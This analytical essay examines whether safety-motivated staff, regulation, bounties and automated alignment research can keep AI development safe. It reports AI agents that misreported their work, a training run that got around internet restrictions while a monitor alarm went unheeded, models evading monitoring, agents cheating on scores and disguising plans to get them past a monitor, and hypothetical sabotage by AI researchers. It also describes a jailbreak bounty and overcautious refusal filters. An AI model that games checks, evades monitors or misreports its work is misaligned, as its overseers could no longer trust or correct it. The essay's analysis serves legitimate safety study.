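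This decision had clear downsides for OpenAI. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, points out that it came just before the company's annual developer conference, and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. He also argues against the suspicion that OpenAI wanted to impress investors by making its technology sound powerful, because investors had been reacting badly to talk of dangerous models and OpenAI would have noticed.

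Of all these decisions, this one best supports the idea that a safety team's findings can stop a release. But customers also had reason to care about the faults. Someone who pays an agent to tidy a database doesn't want it to change the payroll too and then misreport what it did. Customers were much less likely to notice that GPT‑6 Astra's reasoning was hard to monitor, and OpenAI had released that model earlier the same month. Two models are too few to be sure, but these decisions are consistent with safety findings counting for more when customers would also object.

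OpenAI intended to keep the same base model and fix its behaviour in later versions. On 17 November, seven weeks after shelving 6.1, it released GPT‑6.2 Astra. OpenAI claims the new model scored 5.2 points more than GPT‑6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). Shelving 6.1 therefore delayed OpenAI by weeks rather than years. Whether the delay made the product safer depends on how 6.2 would do on the tests that 6.1 failed.

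It is also unclear who made the final decision. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, says the board's Safety and Security Committee supposedly has the power to halt releases. If the committee used that power, its members' motives matter more than the testers'. If Altman made the decision on Jain's advice, the case is evidence that a safety manager can persuade a chief executive, at least when the company's agents are in the news.

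### The letter from staff

In late July 2026, two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, employees of several AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that models could then improve faster than people's ability to understand or control them. Each company was under pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace" progress.

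The open letter from frontier lab employees called for the ability to pace AI development. It didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, though some headlines suggested it did. thezvi writes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that this distinction helped people sign even though they disagreed about how dangerous AI is and whether it is time to act. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* gives examples. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman, who had left OpenAI and become chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start voluntarily, before the government got involved.

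One copy of the letter lists 1,171 signatories, and the number soon passed 1,200. The list isn't broken down by role, so the share who work on safety has to be estimated. The 20 names at the top include chief scientists, company founders and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Only four of the 20 have titles that mention safety, alignment, resilience or interpretability. Leike and Boaz Barak of OpenAI, who also work on alignment, are listed without titles. So at least some signatories had other jobs, but the most prominent ones aren't a fair sample of the rest.

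The counts by company in the table below give a little more information. The first three columns come from figures that thezvi reproduces, with staff numbers taken from LinkedIn. The last column shows how many safety staff would need to have signed to make up half of the signatories.

| Company | Signatories | Share of staff | Safety staff needed for half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 of 5,567 | 9.8% | 273 (4.9% of all staff) |
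| OpenAI | 350 of 10,473 | 3.3% | 175 (1.7%) |
| Google, including DeepMind | 199 of 10,219 | 1.9% | 100 (1.0%) |

All the figures in the last column are possible, so safety staff could be a majority of the signatories at all three companies. But if 3% of Anthropic's employees work on safety, they would be less than a third of its signatories even if they all signed. The evidence fits The Decoder's description of safety researchers as "well represented", but nobody has shown that they were most of the signatories.

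Signing also carried little risk for many people, so it is weak evidence of a safety motive. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and an engineer at Anthropic who signed it was agreeing with her chief executive. Anthropic's higher share may reflect greater concern, or it may reflect the chief executive's support. Signatures on a letter that a company had warned its staff not to sign would be stronger evidence.

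The letter's effect is hard to separate from the attack's. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reports that Altman said on a podcast that week that the industry might have to pace AI development to give society time to adapt. But OpenAI had just disclosed that its own models were behind the attack, and he would have faced questions about it even without the letter. In September, Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with access much like employees have, and Altman promised to match this.

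On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* attributes the agreements mainly to political pressure, while OpenAI connected them with an accord AI companies had signed at the White House. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the arrangement but thinks it falls short of Altman's promise, because the evaluators don't have the same access as employees. For example, Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

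Safety staff may have had more influence on the industry's vocabulary. Korbak and his co-authors say that Jasmine Wang coined the term "pacing" in this sense. Executives who would never have endorsed a "pause" could accept "pacing", and outsiders have begun to work out what it would involve. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose limiting the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable. They want a definition that still works when companies relabel their activities to avoid the limit, so they would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up AI.

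### The people who left

Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024. Fortune names eight other researchers who had left by August, including Schulman. Kokotajlo estimated that the number of people working on AGI safety at OpenAI had fallen from about 30 to about 16.

Leike and Schulman gave different reasons for leaving. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat" to products and that his team had struggled to get computing power, which matches what Fortune's sources had said about the chips. Schulman went to Anthropic to concentrate on alignment, but said that a lack of support for such research at OpenAI was not why he left. He may have been being polite to old colleagues, though if he strongly disagreed, he would have had more reason to say nothing.

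Two more researchers resigned publicly in February 2026. One of them, Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards team at Anthropic, wrote in his resignation letter that the world was in peril from several connected crises, not only from AI. He said he had repeatedly seen, including at Anthropic, how hard it is for people to let their values govern their actions, but he named no particular decision. He resigned about two weeks before the company's new policy took effect, but he didn't connect the two in his letter.

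Zoë Hitzig gave more specific reasons in the New York Times for leaving OpenAI, which she did as it began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. People tell the chatbot about their health, relationships and beliefs, and she feared that a company dependent on advertising would eventually use this information to manipulate them. She had joined to help anticipate such problems and felt that OpenAI had stopped asking the questions she wanted to answer. Her concern was present harms rather than extinction, so her case shows that safety-motivated staff can lose arguments about very different kinds of harm.

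### How many people leave anyway?

A company of 5,000 that loses 10% of its staff each year loses about ten people a week. Two resignations in February are therefore no sign of an exodus, and they are useful as evidence only because of the reasons people gave. Those reasons come from a biased sample, because people who leave for a better salary or a shorter commute don't usually explain why in public.

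The 2024 departures are more striking. AI companies don't publish turnover by team, but the venture capital firm SignalFire estimated in 2025 that OpenAI kept about 67% of its new employees for at least two years. At a steady rate, about 12.5% would leave in eight months, or about four out of 30 safety researchers. By Kokotajlo's count, 14 left. Even if his count is off by several people, the departure rate was well above the estimate for the company.

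But people on the same team don't decide independently whether to leave. After Superalignment's leaders left and OpenAI disbanded the team, the remaining members had new managers and an obvious reason to look elsewhere. They also had unusually good alternatives, because Anthropic was hiring people with exactly their skills. OpenAI lost senior staff from outside the team that year too. Murati and McGrew, who had both helped refuse the team's requests for chips, announced their departures on the same day in September 2024. A fair comparison would count how many members of another research team of about 30 left in the few months after it lost its leaders.

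### Powerless before leaving, or because of it?

If more safety researchers did leave than one would expect, they may have left because they had no influence, or they may have had some influence and lost it by leaving. The order of events at OpenAI favours the first explanation, since managers refused the requests for chips while Sutskever and Leike were still there. Hitzig's account also fits this explanation.

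If the researchers who left OpenAI had a great deal of influence, its decisions should have become noticeably less cautious after they left. The sycophantic update of April 2025 might be an example, but no one has shown that those researchers would have caught it. By 2026, the company was pausing training and shelving a model without them. But by then its agents had attacked another company and public pressure was far greater, so these decisions don't prove that it never needed the researchers. If they had stayed, it might have acted before the attack.

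Safety staff can also be useful even when they feel powerless. For example, a safety team might argue against 20 decisions a year and win twice. Its members may reasonably conclude that nobody listens to them, but if they all resigned, the company would make two more bad decisions every year. An outsider would see only the resignations and the 18 defeats, because companies don't usually announce the mistakes that someone talked them out of.

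Staff who leave can also take their influence elsewhere. Leike took his research to Anthropic, and Kokotajlo became a prominent critic. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* notes that several chief executives suddenly began calling for a slowdown in September 2026, after a leading Anthropic researcher resigned. The timing suggests a connection, but the executives had also faced two months of bad news about escaped agents. A resignation probably has the most effect when events have already made the complaint believable.

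### What staying does to people

Safety-motivated staff who stay at AI companies may keep their influence but stop being motivated by safety. 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice* asked 22 well-informed people whether someone who wants to reduce the risk from AI should take a job that makes AI more capable, and eleven replied. Their answers are impressions and predate most of the events described here, but several discuss how these jobs affect people's beliefs.

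One expert had noticed that people at companies focused on capabilities tend to believe, or come to believe, that alignment will be fairly easy. The expert blamed motivated reasoning and pressure to conform, and recommended spending part of a career outside such companies. Another expert imagined someone who joins OpenAI or DeepMind to learn the trade, befriends AI researchers, comes to admire the systems and ends up believing that the risk is overblown, without ever hearing an argument that would have convinced them at the start. To guard against this, the expert advised keeping friends who worry about AI and continuing to read about the dangers.

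Colleagues can also make someone more worried, as happened to the OpenAI employees who began to care about existential risk only after they joined. A person who becomes less worried may have learned something. To tell learning from conformity, one could ask new employees how large they think the risk is and why, ask again after two years, and compare their answers with those of similar people who had worked elsewhere.

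Other experts thought the influence was worth the risk. One argued that much of the benefit of safety researchers comes from influencing their employers' norms and decisions, rather than from their research. Another called employees part of a company's "conscience" and advised them to spend at least 95% of their time doing their job well, because criticism carries more weight from a high performer. The same expert warned them against getting into a financial position that makes it hard to leave, advice that is difficult to follow when much of their pay is in company shares.

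The expert who worried about changing beliefs would recommend taking a capabilities job to argue for safety only if the job was very senior. But most people need years at a company to get such a job. Suppose 100 people who are worried about safety join, and each year 10% of them stop worrying and 15% of the rest leave. After five years, only about 26 worried people are still there. If the company promotes people partly for sharing its optimism, fewer of those 26 will take part in deciding whether to release a model.

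## Can measurement, rules and pay take the place of motive?

A company that can't count on keeping its worried employees could try to depend on them less. David Robinson argued for something like this in "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, he had spent three and a half years at OpenAI, helped draft its Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches.

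Robinson doesn't accuse his former colleagues at OpenAI of bad motives. The news report *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* quotes him as writing that they "are smart, work hard, and try to make good choices". He objects to the way the company releases a system, waits for something to go wrong and then strengthens the safeguards. He thinks this worked well for chatbots but is too risky for agents that can break into other companies' computers. He wants AI companies to run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, and to learn from people who already know how to do this. *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, from the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻, reports that, as far as he knew, he never met an OpenAI colleague with practical experience of keeping planes or reactors safe.

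OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to.

In an NPR interview, carried in WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), Robinson gives the example of an airport mechanic who has slept badly and checks the wrong box. Other safeguards keep the mistake from causing a crash. They would also help if the mechanic were well rested but didn't care very much.

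### How airlines and reactors do it

American airline rules require someone other than the mechanic who did the work to inspect the most critical repairs, and both people have to sign for them. A mechanic who cares only about keeping his job still has a reason to do the repair properly, because he has to sign for it and a colleague will inspect it.

Reporting is harder to arrange, because a pilot who admits a mistake may lose his licence. In December 1974, a TWA flight approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake about six weeks earlier. The crew told United, which warned its other pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

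The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976, deals with both problems. Pilots send their reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names and passes warnings on to the whole industry. If a pilot broke a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the aviation regulator will normally waive the fine or suspension, with exceptions for crimes and accidents. A pilot who cares only about his licence therefore has a good reason to describe his mistake to people who can learn from it.

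Nuclear engineers rely heavily on redundancy. Many reactors have four separate sensors for an important quantity such as pressure, and shut down automatically if any two of them cross a limit. Suppose each sensor has a 1% chance of missing a dangerous rise. The reactor fails to shut down only if at least three miss it, which happens about four times in a million if the sensors fail independently. Requiring two sensors also prevents a single faulty one from shutting the plant down. This matters for motives, because a manager who loses a day's income to every false alarm will be tempted to switch the alarm off. In the United States, the operator must tell the regulator within four hours if the protection system shuts down a running reactor.

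This kind of redundancy could have helped OpenAI in September 2026, when a model in training got around restrictions on internet access. 华尔街见闻 reports that the monitoring system raised an alarm but didn't stop the model, and someone ended the run manually two and a half hours later. An alarm that stops the run automatically doesn't depend on anyone being worried or awake.

People in these industries do care about safety, though. Pilots have an unusually strong motive to avoid crashes, since they are on the plane. People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace* quotes Robinson himself as writing that "we need to look deeper than specific rules or new laws", to culture. But a culture of care isn't quite the same as a safety motive, since a new engineer can learn from her colleagues to double-check her work without being afraid of anything.

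### Accidents that nobody can learn from

Aviation and nuclear power learned much of this from disasters. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* points out that thousands of people died in hundreds of incidents as these industries learned. After each crash, investigators could study the wreckage and airlines could change their procedures before the next flight. If people permanently lose control of an AI system, they may not get another attempt. Robinson accepts this, so he asks for "something much closer to perfection the first time".

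He therefore wants AI companies to copy habits that two industries had decades to develop, but he thinks AI can't risk the mistakes those industries made along the way. Boaz Barak of OpenAI made a similar point in reply to the essay. According to 华尔街见闻, he thinks AI has advanced in a few years about as far as aviation did between the Wright brothers and an industry that flies billions of people, so it doesn't have the time aviation had to learn from accidents.

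The problem is less severe for smaller failures, which are common at AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of incidents, including attempts by models to escape test environments and evade monitoring, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*. These incidents resemble the United crew's near miss. Every company could learn about them through a shared reporting system, whether or not the engineers who file the reports fear human extinction.

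Aircraft engineers also agree on many of their tests. A wing has to withstand one and a half times the greatest load expected in service. In 1995, Boeing bent the wings of a 777 upwards until they broke, at 154% of that load. Everyone could see the result, and the wings would have broken at the same load with nobody watching. An AI model, however, may behave differently when it is being tested. Robinson worries that models recognise tests and aim for a good score, according to Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, and the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave some evidence of this.

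Redundancy can fail too if the layers share a weakness. In 2011, the Fukushima plant had many backup generators, but the tsunami flooded nearly all of them at once. If an AI company uses one model to do a job and a copy of it to check the result, both may fail together.

### Paying people to find faults

Software companies have long paid rewards, called bug bounties, to outsiders who find security flaws. In terms of the multitask model, a bounty turns hidden work on reliability into something an employer can count, so the person looking for flaws doesn't need to care about the people those flaws could hurt.

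Anthropic ran one of these schemes in February 2025 to test filters meant to stop Claude from helping with chemical weapons. Participants had to get the model to answer eight forbidden questions. Over about a week, 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours trying, in more than 300,000 conversations. Four of them got answers to all eight questions, one by using a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the filters on every question. Anthropic paid $55,000 in total, or about $15 per hour of effort. Most participants got nothing, so many presumably took part for the challenge or the glory as well as the money.

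Anthropic's bounty for jailbreaks worked well as a substitute for a safety motive. In an earlier round, which offered up to $15,000, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. But the filters refused too many harmless requests to be practical. Anthropic loosened them, and in the next round people got past them within days.

But somebody at Anthropic had already chosen chemical weapons as the danger to test for, written the questions and defined success. A participant who noticed that the model flattered lonely people would have earned nothing for reporting it. Bounties also work best for faults that anyone can recognise once shown them. It would be hard to write the terms of a prize for showing that a model behaves well only when there are signs that it is being watched.

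### Audits and legal duties

Companies choose whether to offer bounties, but laws can force them to look for faults. In Illinois, SB 315 provides for annual audits of AI companies from 2028. An auditor could check, for example, whether a company ran the tests its policy requires and whether its alarms stop a training run. An auditor can do this without having any opinion about superintelligence, but needs professional standards and some independence from the company.

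Penalties matter as much as detection. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and to report serious incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The maximum fine is $1 million for each violation. If skipping a test would let a company release a model two weeks earlier and earn an extra $50 million, that fine wouldn't deter the company even if it was certain to be caught, though bad publicity or a lawsuit might.

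SB 53 also protects some whistleblowers. If an employee's job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, their employer may not punish them for telling the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager that they have good reason to think the employer's work poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. The list doesn't include non-profit organisations or journalists, so the law probably wouldn't protect messages like those between Korbak and Greenblatt. The law makes speaking up less risky, but an employee still has to notice the danger and think that reporting it is worth the trouble. These protections therefore mainly help people who already have a safety motive or a strong sense of duty, and do little to replace that motivation.

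The White House accord of 29 September 2026 commits companies to less. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia promised to "self-police", in the phrase Tom's Hardware quotes. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. But it is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. It may help leaders who want to reduce harm reassure themselves that competitors are doing the same, but it gives leaders who don't care about harm little reason to start reducing it.

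All these rules depend on a list of things to check. Suppose a company's policy names five dangers, and an auditor confirms that the company tested for all five. If the model poses a sixth, the audit will be accurate but will miss it. Such lists didn't include whether a model's reasoning is readable until researchers, most of whom worked on safety, argued that companies should measure it. In aviation, accident investigators add to the list after each crash, but somebody has to anticipate the dangers that haven't yet hurt anyone.

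### Research by machines

AI companies have begun to automate safety research, using AI systems that work towards a score and were not chosen for any commitment to safety. This is a better test than any audit of how much measurement can achieve by itself.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports an experiment with agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers chose ten faults, including sycophancy, deception, reward hacking and giving in to jailbreaks, and had the agents look for ways to train each one out of a small open model. Another version of the paper has a more cautious title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026).

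For each fault, four agents began by surveying the published research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, repeating the same steps:

1. An agent read the survey and its colleagues' results, and chose a method.
2. It wrote a short paper describing the method before seeing any results, so that it couldn't invent a justification afterwards.
3. A monitor, also built on Opus 4.8, read the code. It rejected methods that used test data or copied a stronger model's behaviour.
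4. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
5. A separate program scored the trained model and posted the result for the other agents to read.

Each fault had between three and five benchmarks. The score on each one was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that improves from 40% to 70% has closed half the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues combined these shares across benchmarks with a geometric mean, so an agent couldn't do well by improving the easy benchmarks and ignoring a hard one. The geometric mean multiplies n shares together and takes the nth root. If a method closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 57% but the geometric mean is 40%. If it makes no progress on one benchmark, its overall score is zero. A method also failed if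 it clearly damaged the model's knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

The agents made progress on all ten faults, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic. For every fault, the best method also improved the model on another benchmark that the agents had not been told about. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

### The comparison with people

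Chen and colleagues also asked for ideas from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for two and a half years on average. Each had written a paper about at least one of the ten faults, and each was paid $150 an hour for up to eight hours. They produced 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. The agents' best method scored higher than the best human idea on all seven. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to pass the best human idea, and each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips for training.

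The comparison favours the agents, because the people couldn't see their results and try again. The scoring made this a bigger disadvantage, because an idea that worked on three benchmarks and failed on the fourth got zero. On three of the seven faults, no human idea that passed the capability check scored above zero.

The agents also had about 150 scored attempts at each fault, so their best score was partly luck. Suppose every method truly closes 50% of the gap, and measurement error has a standard deviation of five percentage points. The best of 150 methods would then appear to close about 63%, and the best of four about 55%. The agents would appear to lead by eight points even though their methods were no better.

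Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and say they don't treat the result as a direct comparison. They see it as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents find promising methods and people refine those methods. They add that researchers at leading AI companies, with more time, resources and incentive, might have done better than their 28 volunteers.

Anthropic's summary is less careful when it compares the agents' 85% on deception with 20% for six human researchers, because the 20% is the average of the human proposals. The same summary says the agents' best method was 20% better than the best human one, which would mean the best person closed roughly two-thirds of the gap.

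An earlier experiment did allow people to try repeatedly. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues studied how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements, a small-scale version of people supervising machines smarter than they are. A score of 0 means the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it did as well as if it had been trained on the correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting four known methods and reached 0.23. Nine AI agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. However, when the team tried one of the agents' best ideas on a commercial model, the model improved by half a point, which could have been chance.

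Neither experiment measured anyone's motives. But the agents seem to have won by making many attempts with quick, reliable feedback, which doesn't require a safety motive. So, at least for work that a benchmark can score, the results count against claim (a), that a useful result needs a safety-motivated researcher.

### What people still supplied

People chose the ten faults, selected and checked the benchmarks, and wrote the rules about cheating. This work mattered, because when Chen and colleagues gave the agents only one benchmark to improve, the resulting method didn't carry over to new tests. The agents needed several measures of the same fault, and somebody who understood the fault had to find them. A benchmark that mostly tracks capability would have led the agents to improve capability instead of correcting the fault.

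The agents also relied on earlier human research. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own unflattering answers, which builds on a published technique. Removing the literature survey reduced the score on sycophancy from 29.4% to 20.7%, though Chen and colleagues ran this comparison only once. Published research had already given the agents most of what they needed, and giving them a human idea to start from made no difference over 30 runs.

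Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in alignment research is shifting from generating and testing ideas to designing evaluations. If they are right, a safety motive will matter less for the researchers who run the experiments and more for whoever decides what to measure, which is claim (b) in a new setting. The benchmark designers may not need the motive either if a funder asks for a particular benchmark, but then the funder has to know what to ask for.

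The agents sometimes aimed at the score instead of the goal, as people do. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In others, agents built training data that imitated the benchmarks or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the monitor. None of the methods the paper reports came from cheating. In the earlier experiment, agents noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right, so they could label answers correctly without using the weak teacher.

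The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitor caught. The monitor worked partly by reading the agents' reasoning, where they still tended to reveal what they were doing. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most cases, but warns that this may not hold for future models.

### Work that nobody can check

Chen and colleagues chose faults with benchmarks because research on them is safer to automate. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute address the rest of the field in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). They argue that automated research could convince people that a dangerous system is safe even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone.

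The argument begins with tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people judge badly, such as deciding whether a hundred good test results mean that a powerful system is safe to release. The tests are only indirect evidence of safety, because nobody can safely put the system somewhere it could do serious harm and see what happens. Agents that learn from human approval learn to avoid the mistakes reviewers notice, so the remaining mistakes will be the ones reviewers tend to miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would make, such as giving a test file a name from which the model can tell it is being tested.

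Agents built on the same model are also likely to share blind spots. If a safety assessment cites 200 studies by such agents, a reader who treats them as 200 independent pieces of evidence will be far too confident, because many of the studies could contain the same error. Human researchers share assumptions too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect more overlap among agents with the same weights and training data.

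The agents might also be indifferent or opposed to the goal. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* treats this as a separate problem from people's failure to evaluate the work. The table shows what one might see from three equally skilled automated researchers.

| The system's aim | Work that a benchmark scores | Work that nobody can check |
|---|---|---|
| To make AI safer | Good | Good, apart from honest mistakes |
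| To get high scores | Good | Whatever looks convincing |
| To prevent people from controlling AI | Good, to avoid suspicion | Possibly sabotaged |

The middle column is the same for all three systems, so a company can't tell which one it has from success on the ten faults. It could have the same difficulty with three human researchers whose aims differed in similar ways, but it couldn't make thousands of copies of one of them and give the copies most of its safety research.

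This matters most if AI systems train their own successors. In an early trial, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an unfinished version of the more capable Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet closed 65% of the gap on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But Sonnet was trying to improve the result on that same audit, so the 65% figure probably overstates the improvement. The unfinished version had also already received some alignment training.

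Robinson runs into a similar difficulty. He began by asking for arrangements that don't depend on anyone's good intentions, but redundancy can contain a system only while people are better at building barriers than the system is at getting through them. After that, he told NPR, people will need it to "want to do the right thing", so his approach eventually depends on the machine's good intentions.

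Bowkis and colleagues see two main ways forward, though they think neither is ready. Developers could train agents on tasks that people can check and hope that good work carries over to tasks they can't, or break hard judgements into smaller pieces that people can check. Chen and colleagues suggest a more modest tool that would automatically build a benchmark from a few examples of a newly discovered fault. Agents could then work on the fault for $4 an hour, but somebody would have to notice those examples first.
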